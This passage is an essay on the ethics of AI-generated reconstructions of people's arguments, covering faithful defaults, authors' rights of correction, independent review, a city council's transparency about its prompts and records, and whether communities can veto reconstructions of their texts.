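Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine a thousand different people sending the same message and treat its response as a policy. Among a thousand people who paste in the bus driver's letter and ask for "the argument", some are students who would enjoy a stronger version, and some are reporters or officials who will attribute the answer to her. A student who gets the faithful version can ask for a better argument, but a reporter who gets the improved version has no reason to suspect that anything is wrong. The default should therefore be the faithful version, because people can more easily tell when it isn't what they wanted.

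In private study, the user can change nearly everything without permission from the person who made the argument, and may even ask for the weakest version to practise finding flaws. The program should still keep its provenance labels, because private notes sometimes end up in published essays.

Once someone publishes the argument under the author's name, the author has more at stake than the reader. Her approval is worth seeking when it is easy to get, but requiring it would let the evasive candidate for mayor block an accurate account of her words, much as arguers use demands for charity to silence critics. A right of correction gives the author less power and is easier to defend. She can have a misquotation fixed, have a premise that was added to her argument marked as one she denies, and add a short reply. If her text plainly commits her to the premise, the publisher may keep it with her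 denial beside it.

Somebody then has to decide whether a text "plainly commits" its author, and the publisher shouldn't decide alone. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes one model of independent review, the Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals against Meta's decisions about their content and accounts. Its rulings create precedents, which would be useful here because the same dispute about implicit premises will keep coming up. A board of that kind would be far too elaborate for a local newspaper, where an editor who didn't commission the piece could decide. Authors can't use the right if they don't know that the reconstruction exists, so the publisher has to notify them.

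Public decisions call for the most restrictions on whoever runs the system. The council should announce the floor and the rule for ordering versions before it reads any letters. The simplest rule is to show the most faithful version first and order ties at random. The council should send each writer her reconstruction, give her time to correct it before the vote, and let her choose to have councillors read only the original. Councillors need to see her own two sentences above the premises in every case, so that she doesn't lose influence by not answering a follow-up. The record should include the rejected versions so that people can tell whether the heritage argument was missing from the letters or only from the output.

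Such a record may reveal private details from the letters, but the council can manage this by removing names and addresses. Disclosing the prompts is more contentious, because the company that supplies the system may want to keep them secret. It can argue that they are valuable and that publishing them would help people write letters designed to exploit the system. But the council is using those prompts to decide what residents said to it, and if it can't disclose them, it would do better to have its staff read the letters.

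People disagree about whether a community should ever be able to veto a reconstruction. Suppose a congregation asks a magazine not to print a reconstruction of one of its prayers. Its members may say, with some justification, that they address the prayer to God and that a list of premises exposes it to attack by strangers. A former member may answer that the prayer shaped how her family treated her and that she is entitled to examine what it assumes. If the prayer is public, her interest seems strong enough to override a veto, though the magazine should print the congregation's objection next to the list. If the congregation has never let outsiders hear the prayer, the case for leaving it alone is much stronger, mainly because of confidentiality, which would apply equally to a perfectly faithful reconstruction.
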